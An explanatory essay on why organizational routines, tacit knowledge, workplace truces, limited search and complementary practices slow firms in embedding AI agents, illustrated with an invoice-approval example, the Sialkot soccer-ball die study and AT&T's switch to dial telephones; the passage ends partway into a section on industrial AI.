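# Organizational routines as a barrier to deploying AI agents

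## What an organizational routine is and what it takes to embed an AI agent

An organizational routine is a repeated pattern of action that several people carry out together to get a kind of work done, such as hiring an employee or paying a supplier. Economists and organization theorists have studied routines for decades, partly because firms do most of their work through them and partly because they are hard to replace on purpose. Firms can now buy AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves, but an agent that can do a task still has to fit into the routine of the people who already do it. How fast firms manage this affects how soon AI changes the economy and how much time people have to work out how to supervise it.

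### Habits, routines and manuals

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, gave routines a central place in the theory of the firm. They argued that a firm mostly does today what it did yesterday, rather than surveying everything it could do and picking the best option, as textbooks assumed. They called a firm's regular ways of behaving "routines", but used the word loosely, sometimes even for one person's skill. The organization theorists Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, narrowed the term to require several people whose actions depend on one another.

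A routine differs from a habit because one person's action is the next person's cue. A clerk who always opens the post before the email has a habit, and can drop it without asking anyone. Nelson and Winter describe a working organization as a flow of messages, using "message" broadly. A half-built car that reaches a worker's station is a message, and so is an invoice in the mail, or the clock at ten on the last working day of the month. Each member has to know which action a message calls for. A crane operator, for example, has to recognize the hand signal for "down a little more" and lower the hook. Nobody needs to know anyone else's job or be able to describe the whole. Nelson and Winter say that organizations "remember by doing," meaning that they keep their know-how largely by using it.

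A routine also differs from the written procedure for it. Blueprints and manuals are only a small part of what an organization has to remember, in Nelson and Winter's account, and the official standard is often a poor guide to what happens. The working day may run from nine to five on paper while little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Deadlines slip by days or weeks, and everyone allows for it. If some people suddenly went back to the official standard, they could upset the coordination that the others rely on. (Unions know this, which is why working to rule is a form of protest.)

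Nelson and Winter made their claim about large organizations that provide visibly the same goods or services over long periods. They thought it applied less well to research laboratories and consulting firms, but it applies very well to paying suppliers.

### The routine as people describe it and as they perform it

Feldman and Pentland distinguish two aspects of a routine. The "ostensive" aspect, or described routine, is the general idea people have in mind when they talk about "how we hire." The "performative" aspect, or performed routine, consists of particular actions by particular people at particular times and places. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues explain in a later handbook chapter, *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, that the two aspects depend on each other. People need the description to recognize and repeat the pattern, but nothing happens until they perform it. Performances can also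 change the description when someone departs from the usual way, the departure works, and others copy it until it becomes the usual way.

The described routine includes workers' own ideas of how the work is done and is distinct from the manual. Pentland and Feldman made this distinction in 2005 with a story that Matsubayashi (2025) retells in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*. A car dealership had a poster on the wall stating that the customer is always right. A mechanic laughed and explained that management had put it up. The poster is an artifact, a thing that someone made to shape the work. The mechanic's own idea of how the shop treats customers belongs to the described routine, and what the mechanic does when a customer complains is the performance. A firm that wants to hand work to an agent therefore has to look at the described routine, the performance,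 and artifacts such as the manual, which is the easiest of these to obtain.

Theorists still argue over the terms. Matsubayashi traces how Feldman's reading of "ostensive" shifted until 2016, when Feldman proposed "patterning" instead. The new term puts the actions first and treats the pattern as something people keep making. The older distinction is good enough for a firm installing an agent, because the practical problem is that what people describe differs from what they do.

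Even dull clerical work can be done in many different ways. *The (N)Ever-Changing World* (Pentland, Hærem and Hillison, 2011) studied how four organizations processed invoices and found hundreds of different sequences of action. The mix changed significantly within five months, although nobody outside had intervened. One theory of routines predicts a few stable sequences, with odd ones turning up mainly when an odd invoice comes in. But atypical sequences were associated with the experience of the people doing the work, not with large invoices from unusual vendors. The sample is small and the study predates today's agents, but it is direct evidence on the kind of task that firms now want to automate. It suggests that a firm cannot work out how its staff handle invoices by looking at the invoices.

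Completed paperwork can also misrepresent how work gets done. Feldman and colleagues cite a 1983 study by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman of an office routine for filing in triplicate. The routine had seven clearly defined steps, but it became complicated as soon as people had to carry it out. Staff used their practical judgment to make it look, at the end, as if they had followed the sequence. An agent that learned the job from the completed files would learn the seven steps but miss the judgment staff used. In a large firm, the job may also vary from place to place. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* describes a professional-services firm, active in more than 170 countries, that had dozens of regional versions of the "same" process.

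*Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) used a failed software implementation to argue that designing an artifact is not enough to produce the pattern of action its designers hope for. The written instructions that a firm gives an AI agent are also an artifact. They may control what the agent does quite closely, but they have much less influence over how the people around it respond.

### Agents, adoption and embedding

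An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and carries out a multi-step task itself, using software tools. For example, an agent opens a spreadsheet, corrects it and sends it on, whereas a chatbot answers a question about it. In practice the two overlap, because chatbots also use tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, OpenAI's agent Codex used at least one outside tool in 60.3% of its turns, compared with 21.9% for its chatbot ChatGPT. The paper notes that tool use is only a rough sign of agency.

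Adoption means that a firm obtains and uses an AI system, however lightly, which can take as little as an afternoon. Embedding means making an agent a regular part of a working process, with access, authority, checks and someone answerable for it. Johnston and colleagues argue that, for agents, whether people use the tool matters less than what work they delegate and whether they begin to organize their work around delegation. They also found that use differed widely between groups of users, and inferred that it depends not only on the model's ability but also on access to files and systems, managers' expectations, staff skills, and whether anyone has set up a way to review the results. The inference is reasonable, though the groups also do different kinds of work, and all six authors work for OpenAI or under contract to it.

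Put in the order in which a firm has to settle them, the requirements for embedding are these:

1. Access. The agent must be able to read the records that the work draws on, and write to the systems where the results go.
2. A stated task. Someone has to decide where the agent's part begins and ends, and what counts as a good result.
3. Rules for exceptions. The agent needs to know which irregular cases it may settle, which it must pass on, and to whom.
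4. Authority to act. The firm must decide whether the agent may commit its money or its name, and up to what limit, or whether it may only recommend.
5. Checks on the output. Somebody, or some other system, has to look at enough of the work to catch errors, and be able to stop it.
6. A person who answers for it. When something goes wrong, a named human being has to explain it and put it right.

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. A task needs boundaries before anyone can write rules for its exceptions, and a prudent manager will not grant the agent authority before knowing how it handles those exceptions. Someone must also check the work before anyone can seriously answer for it.

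### An agent that approves supplier invoices

An imaginary pump manufacturer receives 3,000 invoices a month. All numbers in this example are illustrative. The firm wants an agent to take over from the clerk who handles supplier invoices, and the agent can read a document and compare figures as well as the clerk can. One morning an invoice for €10,400 arrives from a valve supplier.

The first step is receiving the invoice. According to the manual, suppliers send each invoice to a single mailbox and quote the order number. In practice, some suppliers send invoices to a buyer they know, who forwards them with a chain of unrelated emails. The clerk splits up files that contain three invoices and notices when a "new" invoice is last month's with a different number. This part of the example is realistic. Northeastern University's *Inside the Noise* (2026), a post about real-estate invoices by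 a researcher who works with an invoice-software start-up, describes bundled invoices, irrelevant email text and confusing date formats. Standard software can do part of the clerk's job. The duplicate checker described in Celonis' *Default duplicate invoice patterns* compares the invoice's reference, date, value and vendor name by default. The agent would need access to the mailbox, the buyers' forwarded mail and the payment history, which probably belong to three different departments.

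Next the clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The manual requires all three to agree to within 2%. The order was for 200 valves at €50 each, or €10,000. The invoice fails both checks because it adds €400 for freight, which is 4%, and the warehouse has recorded only 180 valves. The clerk phones the warehouse and learns that the other 20 valves are on a pallet by the door. They haven't been recorded yet because the warehouse enters late deliveries on Fridays. An agent with full access to the warehouse system would wrongly conclude that only 180 valves had arrived. It also needs a way to ask the warehouse, and someone there who will answer it.

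The freight charge is an exception, and on paper every exception goes back to the purchasing department, but the clerk sends back very few. A buyer agreed by email last spring to pay this supplier's freight, and the clerk has approved it ever since. Before an agent can do the same, someone must decide whether the buyer's email is now a rule, whether it covers other suppliers, and how high the freight may go. Past decisions may not settle these questions. In Northeastern University's *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), the same researcher points out that invoice coding, the assignment of each charge to the right account, depends on rules specific to each customer, and that the past answers a system might learn from are incomplete or inconsistent.

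The agent's value also depends on the exceptions. Suppose that 2,400 of the 3,000 invoices are clean and take the clerk two minutes each, and that the other 600 take fifteen minutes each. The clerk then spends 80 hours a month on the clean invoices and 150 on the exceptions. An agent that handles only the clean invoices processes four-fifths of the total but saves about a third of the clerk's time.

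The manual requires the production manager to examine and approve any invoice above €5,000. In practice, the manager approves the whole batch on Thursday afternoon and opens only the invoices that the clerk has marked. The clerk therefore does the actual checking, and if an agent replaces the clerk, the manager may keep signing invoices that no one has checked. The firm would have to decide what the agent may approve alone and give someone the time to examine a sample of the rest.

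The next step is payment, which the manual sets at thirty days after receipt. In practice, the treasurer delays large payments at the end of a quarter, and the clerk quietly asks for early payment to a small supplier that is short of cash. When a supplier writes to announce a new bank account, the manual requires written confirmation, but the clerk phones someone whose voice is familiar, which is a better defense against fraud. An agent would need a payment limit, instructions about timing that the treasurer may not want to put in writing, and a way to confirm bank details without relying on the suspicious message.

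If the firm pays the valve supplier twice, the clerk notices, calls the supplier and gets a credit note. If an agent replaces the clerk, someone else must take on that duty, with a record of what the agent did and the power to reverse it. An article co-written by a Microsoft executive, and reported by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, advises managing agents under the same accountability structures as human teams. That works only if a person is ultimately accountable, since an agent cannot explain itself to an angry supplier as a responsible manager can.

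Embedding the agent depends on the warehouse, the buyers, the production manager and the treasurer, on their unwritten know-how, and on small compromises between them that nobody is keen to reopen. It hardly depends on whether the agent can read an invoice. If agents can already do the task, what determines how fast firms embed them?

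## Why routines persist: unwritten knowledge, settled conflicts and limited search

How quickly a firm replaces a routine depends largely on what else the routine does for the people who work in it. Nelson and Winter gave three reasons why firms hold on to their routines. Staff keep much of their know-how only by using it, a working routine settles conflicts that nobody wants to reopen, and managers rarely look for an alternative until results disappoint them. Nelson and Winter wrote long before AI agents existed, but all three reasons apply to a firm that wants to hand work to one.

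### Know-how that people keep by using it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully state. Nelson and Winter took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave the example of swimming. Swimmers stay afloat by not fully emptying their lungs when they breathe out and filling them more than usual when they breathe in, yet few of them know they do this. Their teachers may not know it either, but they can still teach by watching swimmers and correcting them.

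Some skills are more tacit than others. Algebra is easier to explain in words than carpentry, and carpentry is easier to explain than gymnastics. People also explain more of what they know when the stakes are high. In a few emergencies, someone on the ground has talked a person with no pilot training through landing a small plane by radio. A firm can therefore learn much of what its staff know, but someone has to spend time drawing it out.

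In an organization this knowledge is also spread across people, such as the clerk and the warehouse staff at the pump manufacturer. It is weakest for rare events, because people get little practice at them. If the firm asks the clerk for a list of exceptions, the clerk will probably remember last month's and forget the one that comes up every other year. Once an agent handles the ordinary invoices, the clerk's skill starts to fade, which makes it harder for the firm to go back to the old routine.

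Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, observed routines forming in a laboratory. Pairs of people played Target the Two, a card game that uses the two, three and four of one red suit and one black suit. Each pair tried to move the red two onto a target square. One player could swap a card onto the target only if it matched the color of the card already there, and the other only if it matched the number. The players could not talk or see each other's card.

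Suppose the black four is on the target. The pair can get the red two there in two ways. The number player can lay the red four on the black four, and the color player can then lay the red two on top. Or the color player can lay the black two on the black four, and the number player can follow with the red two. The better route depends on who holds which card and where the other cards are. Each player has to work out part of the solution and fit it to what the partner seems to be doing.

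With practice, the pairs developed interlocking patterns of play that had the main features of organizational routines. The pairs became faster and more reliable, but sometimes kept to their usual sequence when the cards favored a different one. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded from the players' behavior that each had stored a part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which works fairly automatically and is hard to put into words. The economist Massimo Egidi repeated the experiment with a large number of pairs, and routines emerged again (Egidi 1995, *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*).

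The two partners in the game want the same thing, and neither has a job or a budget to defend, but they still fell into habits and kept them after they stopped being useful. Conflict therefore can't fully explain why routines persist. A silent card game is a poor model of an office in other ways. Colleagues can talk, which should help them notice a bad habit, but they have also practiced it for years.

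Nelson and Winter write that when an employee with important knowledge leaves, the successor has to learn it more or less from scratch. That knowledge may be a feel for which demands are urgent, or what to do when a particular machine vibrates too much. The successor can use whatever clues the predecessor left and ask people in neighboring jobs, but their advice isn't fully reliable because they may take the chance to redefine the job in their own favor.

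An agent that takes over the clerk's work starts in much the same position as a human successor, with the large advantage that it can read ten years of email in an afternoon. But nobody emailed about the pallet by the warehouse door, and buyers who say how the clerk "always" treated freight charges may be describing the treatment they want.

### The truce

Nelson and Winter use "truce" to mean the settlement of conflicting interests within a working routine. Supervisors and staff have settled how much work gets done and how often anyone complains about it. Executives have stopped, for the moment, trying to take over each other's departments. People still grumble, but predictably, and nobody demands a major change in the terms.

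Those terms are mostly unwritten, which makes people cautious. Someone may drop a sensible proposal because colleagues could take it as the start of a fight. Others may reject a harmless suggestion in case it is a test of whether they will defend their position. An outsider may then see an easy improvement that nobody inside is willing to propose.

It is hard to show that conflict keeps firms from improving a routine, because an outsider seldom knows whether the improvement was worth making. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, were unusually well placed to judge, because they had invented the improvement themselves. They worked in Sialkot, Pakistan, where about 135 firms made soccer balls. Most balls have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Unlike hexagons,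 pentagons leave gaps when laid side by side, and cutters were wasting 20 to 24% of each sheet they cut into pentagons.

The researchers' new die packed the pentagons more tightly, so a cutter could get 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. This would lower the median firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The firm would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

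In May 2012 the researchers gave the die, with a half-hour demonstration, to 35 randomly selected firms. Another 18 firms got $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 got nothing. The researchers expected the first group to start using the die quickly, and planned to study how it spread. Fifteen months later, only five of those 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it, as had one firm that received nothing.

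The reason seems to be how firms paid their cutters. More than 90% of firms paid by the piece, and the new die was slower, at least at first, so cutters would earn less per hour while the owner kept the savings on material. The researchers cautiously estimated that pentagons would take twice as long to cut. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so a cutter's hourly earnings would fall by a quarter.

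Some cutters protected themselves by misleading the owner. In one factory, a cutter privately told the research team that the new die gave 10 to 12 extra pentagons per sheet, then told the owner it gave two to four. Of 18 firms that explained why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. The firm that had adopted the die without being given a free one paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus, and eventually bought 40 of the dies.

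To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded all 31 of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. At 15 of the firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's earnings. Printers had to adjust slightly to the new layout. To collect the money, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the die well.

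Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the payment group had adopted it and none in the reminder group had, though one did in the next six months. Atkin and colleagues estimate that being in the payment group raised the probability of adoption by 32 percentage points in the short run.

The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the six-month result even under a statistical test designed for small samples. The payment came with an explanation to the owner, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The money probably didn't work simply by covering the firm's costs. Cost alone would explain why firms had held back only if most faced interest rates of between 14% and 134% a month, but they reported rates of 9% to 25% a year.

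An earlier change in the same city supports the researchers' account. In 1994 firms began using a die that cut two pentagons at once, which let cutters work faster and earn more. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance. These are memories from twenty years later, but they suggest that cutters did not object to new dies as such.

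This history also helps explain why owners listened to cutters who had a stake in the answer. Cutters and owners both gain from a faster die and both lose from a useless one, so the cutter's advice is usually good. The advice is wrong when a die saves material but slows cutting.

Owners could easily have afforded to compensate the cutters. Even if pentagons took twice as long to cut, this would have added about 0.15% to the median firm's cost per ball, against a saving of about 1% on material. But when Atkin and colleagues asked owners why they hadn't tied pay to use of the die, the most common answer was that workers would then expect further incentives. Most of the cutters said it wasn't their place to make suggestions about pay. Both sides left the pay system alone, as in a truce, and the firms continued to waste material.

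A clerk has more to lose from an agent than a cutter had from the die. The cutters would have kept their jobs, but a clerk who explains every exception may be helping to eliminate their own job, so a month's pay is unlikely to be enough to get the clerk's help. The Harvard Business School AI Institute recommends capturing expert judgment as a "codified asset" instead of a "protected credential." That is reasonable advice for the employer, but it asks experts to give up what makes them hard to replace. A firm that wants their help would probably have to offer something in return, such as a guaranteed job or a share of the savings.

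Managers also depend on these people to tell them whether the agent works. The clerk can truthfully report that the agent rejected a valid freight charge without mentioning that nobody gave the agent the buyer's email. Managers may have their own reasons to keep quiet. An agent that logs every approval would show how few invoices the production manager opens before signing.

### Search that starts with disappointment

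Even if everyone would cooperate, somebody has to go looking for a better way to do the work. Nelson and Winter assumed that firms do this rarely. In their models of economic growth, a firm follows a rule that goes roughly like this:

1. The firm compares its results, such as its return on capital, with a level that it considers acceptable.
2. If the results reach that level, it keeps its present methods and looks no further.
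3. If they fall short, it searches. It may look for variations on what it already does, in which case it is more likely to find a small change than a large one. Or it may look at what other firms do, in which case it is more likely to find a common method than a rare one.
4. It compares what it has found with its present method, and switches only if the new one looks cheaper at current prices.
5. Otherwise it carries on as before until the next comparison.

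Under this rule, a firm that earns 12% and considers 10% acceptable never finds out about a method that would earn it 15%. It may eventually lose business to a competitor that uses the better method, but that process changes which firms survive, and it can take a long time.

Experience with an old routine can keep a firm from adopting a better one. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organizations use a routine more after it has met their targets and less after it has failed, and how they get better at whatever they use. A superior method can then look worse in a trial, because the staff have years of experience with the old method and almost none with the new one. The paper calls this a competency trap. A firm could easily fall into it by comparing a three-week trial of an agent with the work of a clerk who has done the job for ten years.

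Sialkot also offers some evidence of limited search. The densest known packing of pentagons had appeared in a mathematics journal in 1990 and was in Wikipedia's article on pentagons. Atkin and colleagues first paid a consultant, who had apparently introduced the earlier dies, to find an improvement, but the consultant spent several days in the city and found nothing. Then one of the researchers happened to see the pattern in an online video of a Chinese factory.

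Almost every firm in Sialkot had meanwhile kept wasting a fifth of each sheet. They were making a profit, and the competitors they could most easily copy were wasting just as much. (One owner had seen the pattern in China and meant to use it on a larger press, but had not yet done so.) This fits the search rule, although nobody measured what profit the owners considered acceptable. Limited search can't explain why firms ignored the die after researchers gave it to them for free. That explanation has to include the cutters.

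The pump manufacturer has no obvious reason to search either. It pays its suppliers, and the clerk's 230 hours a month are in the budget. A manager would see no failure, even if an agent could do much of the work at a fraction of the cost.

The professional-services firm with dozens of regional versions of the "same" process shows how all three reasons could work together. The Harvard Business School AI Institute calls this buildup of inconsistent workflows "process debt." Each regional office has its own unwritten knowledge and its own settlement between the people involved. If an office meets its targets, nobody has much reason to compare its process with another region's. The account gives no cause for the differences, and some may exist for good reasons, such as local law. Before an agent can do the work in every region, someone has to go through the versions and find out which differences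 matter.

The search rule does not easily explain why many managers in recent years have been looking for uses for AI without any failure to prompt them. Nelson and Winter noted, however, that searching can itself be a routine, as when a firm spends 4% of its sales on research every year whatever its results. Seeing what other firms achieve may also raise the level of performance that managers consider acceptable.

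The other half of the rule, that firms search for solutions close to what they already do, probably holds up better. A manager whose board wants to see AI in use can give the clerk a chatbot to draft emails to suppliers, which counts as adoption and disturbs nobody. Searching further, by asking whether the firm needs a purchase order, a delivery record and an approval for every €50 valve, is much less comfortable.

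### When routines change quickly

Feldman and Pentland object to treating routines mainly as a source of inertia. They point out that people can change a routine simply by performing it, as the staff in the invoice-processing study did.

Nelson and Winter also describe how routine work can lead to change. A repairman fixing a machine may notice that this fault has become common since the supplier began making a part from aluminum, and suggest operating the machine differently. The firm may end up replacing the machine with another kind, even though everyone involved was trying to restore the old routine.

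The objection is correct, but most of this change is small, and the people who do the work choose it and can drop a variation that causes trouble. Embedding an agent requires several people to change what they do at about the same time, in a direction someone else has chosen, and a routine can change gradually for years without changing in that direction.

Cardiac surgery is a harder test because the change was large and came from outside. *Disrupted Routines* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2001) followed 16 hospitals learning a less invasive way to operate on the heart. In the conventional operation, the surgeon opens the chest and can see and touch the heart. The new method required surgeons to work through a small cut between the ribs and rely on other members of the team to report what was happening inside the patient. Nurses and technicians used to following the surgeon's lead now had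 to speak up.

Everyone in the operating room already knew the conventional operation extremely well, which made it harder for the team to relearn how to work together. Drawing on 165 interviews at the same hospitals, *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) identifies the precision of the old routine as a specific barrier to learning.

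All 16 hospitals had highly regarded cardiac departments, but they differed greatly in how far they managed to adopt the procedure. At the successful hospitals, leaders chose team members carefully and persuaded them that the change mattered. The team practiced together before the first operation, used the early cases to try new ways of working, and afterward discussed how to improve. People felt safe enough to point out problems. In a 2002 interview in Cath Lab Digest, *Shortening Team Learning Curve*, Edmondson's group contrasted teams that approached the operation as a joint effort, something "we can do," with teams in which the surgeon expected interchangeable assistants to help.

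The study relies on interviews and observation at hospitals that had chosen to buy the technology, so it can't prove that these methods caused the success. But it shows that skilled people can replace a tightly coordinated routine, and that some groups manage this much better than others with the same equipment. It also suggests that installing an agent abruptly and giving staff only a written guide is a bad way to start.

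Routines can therefore change quickly when the people who carry them out gain from the change, or at least don't lose by it, as with the 1994 die. It also helps if they can see that the old way is failing, if they have time to practice the new way together, and if the change leaves the surrounding work alone. Edmondson (2003) notes in *Framing for Learning* that new technology is especially difficult to introduce when it challenges how people or groups already depend on each other.

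Nelson and Winter give an example of how hard this can be to know in advance. A firm that develops a new product can simply write "ship to warehouses" in its plan, as long as its existing shipping routine suits the product. If the new product is more delicate than the old one, the firm may have to change how it ships or redesign the product to survive the journey. Similarly, an agent that processes invoices may seem to replace only one clerk but also require the warehouse to start recording its deliveries every day.

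## Why automating one task disturbs others

If the pump manufacturer has to change its warehouse along with the clerk's job, each change may be worthless without the other. Economists call two practices complementary when adopting one raises the gain from adopting the other. Complementarity can keep a firm in an old routine even if the staff share everything they know, nobody's job is at risk, and managers are looking for a better one.

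### Changing one thing at a time

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed this idea in papers on manufacturing in 1990 and 1995. They argued that a firm's practices fit together, so a firm that adopts a new production method and leaves everything around it alone can end up worse off. The formal definition compares the gain from one practice with and without the other. Let V(agent, process) be the yearly value of a way of working, where 1 means that the firm has the agent or the new process and 0 means that it doesn't. The two are complementary if:

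V(1,1) − V(0,1) ≥ V(1,0) − V(0,0)

The left side is what the agent adds under the new process, and the right side is what it adds under the old one.

Suppose that under the pump manufacturer's new process, all invoices go to one mailbox, the warehouse records each delivery on the day it arrives, and the buyers keep a list of the freight charges they have agreed to pay. The values below are illustrative.

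| | No agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old process | 100 | 85 |
| New process | 90 | 130 |

The agent alone lowers the value from 100 to 85, because it rejects invoices for valves that have already arrived and someone has to correct the errors. The new process alone lowers it to 90, because the warehouse and the buyers spend time on records that the clerk never needed. Together they raise it to 130. The agent therefore lowers the value by 15 under the old process and raises it by 40 under the new one.

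A firm that changes one thing at a time stays at 100, because either change alone would lower it to 85 or 90. Careful, separate trials of the agent and the new process would correctly show that each loses money. Nelson and Winter's search rule would lead the firm to reject both.

A firm is stuck only if every change loses money when made alone, and complementarity by itself doesn't guarantee that. If the agent alone were worth 105, it would still add more under the new process than under the old one, but the firm could buy the agent first, profit a little, and change the process later.

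Changing linked steps is even harder when different people are responsible for them. The warehouse manager would bear the burden of daily recording while the accounts department would benefit, so neither has a reason to go first. Someone with authority over both has to require the two changes at once.

Even then the firm has to get through the transition. Suppose it installs the agent at once and needs six months to change the process. It loses 7.5 in that time, then gains 30 a year, and has made up the loss three months later. This is an excellent investment, but a manager who reviews it after five months will see only losses. (A new firm can avoid the problem by starting with both.)

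### AT&T and the switchboard

AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century, waited thirty years to begin replacing its telephone operators with machines, then took almost sixty years to finish. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company records, newspapers and census data to find out why.

Almon Strowger invented mechanical call switching in 1889. A few independent telephone companies bought the system, especially for rural exchanges where they struggled to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company kept testing, and in 1917 it began advising its regional companies to install mechanical switching in large cities.

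AT&T put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the company's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T converted its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, on June 4, 1978. The last hand-operated switchboard in the country, in a farming town near Fresno, stayed in use until 1991, according to Rinehart's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (2024).

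AT&T had most of what a firm needs to adopt a technology quickly, including capital, capable managers and its own equipment manufacturing. It also had a strong motive, since operators made up more than half of its workforce by the 1920s and it was running short of suitable recruits.

Telephone operators did much more than connect calls. The operator who answered a call also monitored and timed it, and wrote the ticket for the bill. Others looked up numbers or helped callers whose calls had failed. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and accounts on the assumption that a person would connect each call.

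To replace its telephone operators with machines, AT&T had to change many other parts of its business. Every customer needed a telephone with a dial, and often a new number and a new directory. AT&T had to rewire its exchanges and put up some new buildings. It had to find other ways to provide information and emergency services, hire mechanics, and keep temporary operators in jobs that were about to disappear. It also had to persuade the managers of its regional companies, who doubted that the machines were reliable or would save money. Replacing wages with capital costs changed its accounts too, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

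Even the existing telephone numbers didn't suit dialing. In large cities, callers asked the operator for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial has only ten positions. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Then it had to teach the public to dial, through newspapers, radio, movie previews and demonstrations. Some customers were annoyed that they now had to do the operator's job.

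Feigenbaum and Gross could measure one part of this reorganization, the workforce. They compared employment before and after the changeover in cities of up to 100,000 people, using cities that had not changed over as a control. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics rose. Electrical engineers partly replaced electricians. The remaining operators were older on average, probably because the calls that still needed a person were the difficult ones.

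They also built a model to show how one task can hold up the rest. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and installation. Each involves a task of its own and a central task that all the activities share, which at AT&T was connecting calls. Automating both tasks lowers the cost of an activity by α, half of it from each task. The activity also costs β less if both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. An activity therefore costs:

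- 1 − β if the firm automates nothing;
- 1 − α/2 if it automates only the central task;
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything.

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, which are illustrative values, the cost starts at 0.85, rises to 0.90 if the firm automates only the central task, and falls to 0.65 if it automates everything. The invoice table shows the same pattern with values instead of costs. Whenever β is larger than α/2, automating the central task alone raises the cost, even if the machine is free. Automating everything may be profitable, but a firm with ten activities then has to make eleven investments. It may have to wait until the machines improve or its market grows, and then change a great deal at once.

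Nobody has measured β for AT&T, so the model shows how complementarity could have delayed the firm, but not by how much. The machines were also not good enough to match operators on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

Small markets came last for a different reason. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections. On that assumption, a city with a hundred times as many subscribers as a town saves about ten thousand times as much by automating. The town may save too little to pay for the equipment.

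The order in which cities adopted mechanical switching fits this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it changed over.

Complementarity and immature technology mainly explain the first thirty of AT&T's ninety years, and small markets explain much of the next sixty. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the full ninety years to organizational friction.

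AT&T may also have automated slowly because it was a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulation rewarded capital spending and because Britain and Australia took about as long. But state-owned postal organizations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

### Technologies that spread quickly

Many important technologies spread fast because little else had to change. American farmers quickly adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, and they did not have to farm very differently to use it. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without significant changes in medical practice.

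The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb drew a similar distinction for AI in their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*. A "point solution" fits into an existing task without changing the work around it, as when a bank uses AI to detect fraudulent transactions. A "system solution" is worthwhile only if the firm redesigns the work around it. Their example is an online retailer that predicts what customers want and ships it before they order. Such a retailer would need a very different way of handling returns.

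A firm may struggle to tell in advance whether automating one task will require changes to others. Barcode scanners replaced some of the work of store clerks in the 1970s, but to get the full benefit, stores also needed inventory software, trained staff, and suppliers who printed the codes on their packaging. When the US tax authority automated the processing of returns in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new system of taxpayer numbers and move work from branch offices to central ones. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the automated tasks in such cases were routine but tied to many others.

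The same AI model can be used as a point solution or a system solution. At the pump manufacturer, software that warns the clerk about duplicate invoices is a point solution, because the clerk reads the warning and carries on as before. An agent that approves invoices is a system solution. Firms will probably start with point solutions, so adoption can rise quickly while embedding lags far behind.

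### The productivity J-curve

If many firms go through a costly transition at about the same time, the losses may show up in national statistics. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for the resulting pattern, in which measured productivity falls after firms adopt a new technology and rises later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the idea in 2021, partly to explain why computers and other general-purpose technologies took so long to raise productivity.

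Part of their explanation is about measurement. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten of them off production to redesign how it works. Output falls by about a tenth while the number of workers stays the same, so measured productivity falls. The new design is valuable, but it doesn't count as output because nobody sells it. When the design later helps the firm produce more, it doesn't count as an input either, so measured productivity rises by more than it should.

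According to this explanation, the fall is partly an illusion. The fall from 100 to 85 in the invoice table, however, is a real loss, because the agent is rejecting good invoices. The difference matters in practice because better accounting would fix only the illusory kind of loss.

### AI in American factories before agents

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found signs of losses among manufacturers. Working with the US Census Bureau, they analyzed about 28,500 plants that the bureau had surveyed in 2021 about their use of AI. A second dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms let them compare each firm in 2012 and 2017 and follow its growth until 2021.

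The surveys predate the release of ChatGPT, and the AI they covered was mostly from before agents, such as machine vision to inspect products or software to forecast sales and decide when a machine needed maintenance. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used little. The researchers combined the survey answers into an index of how much AI each plant used.

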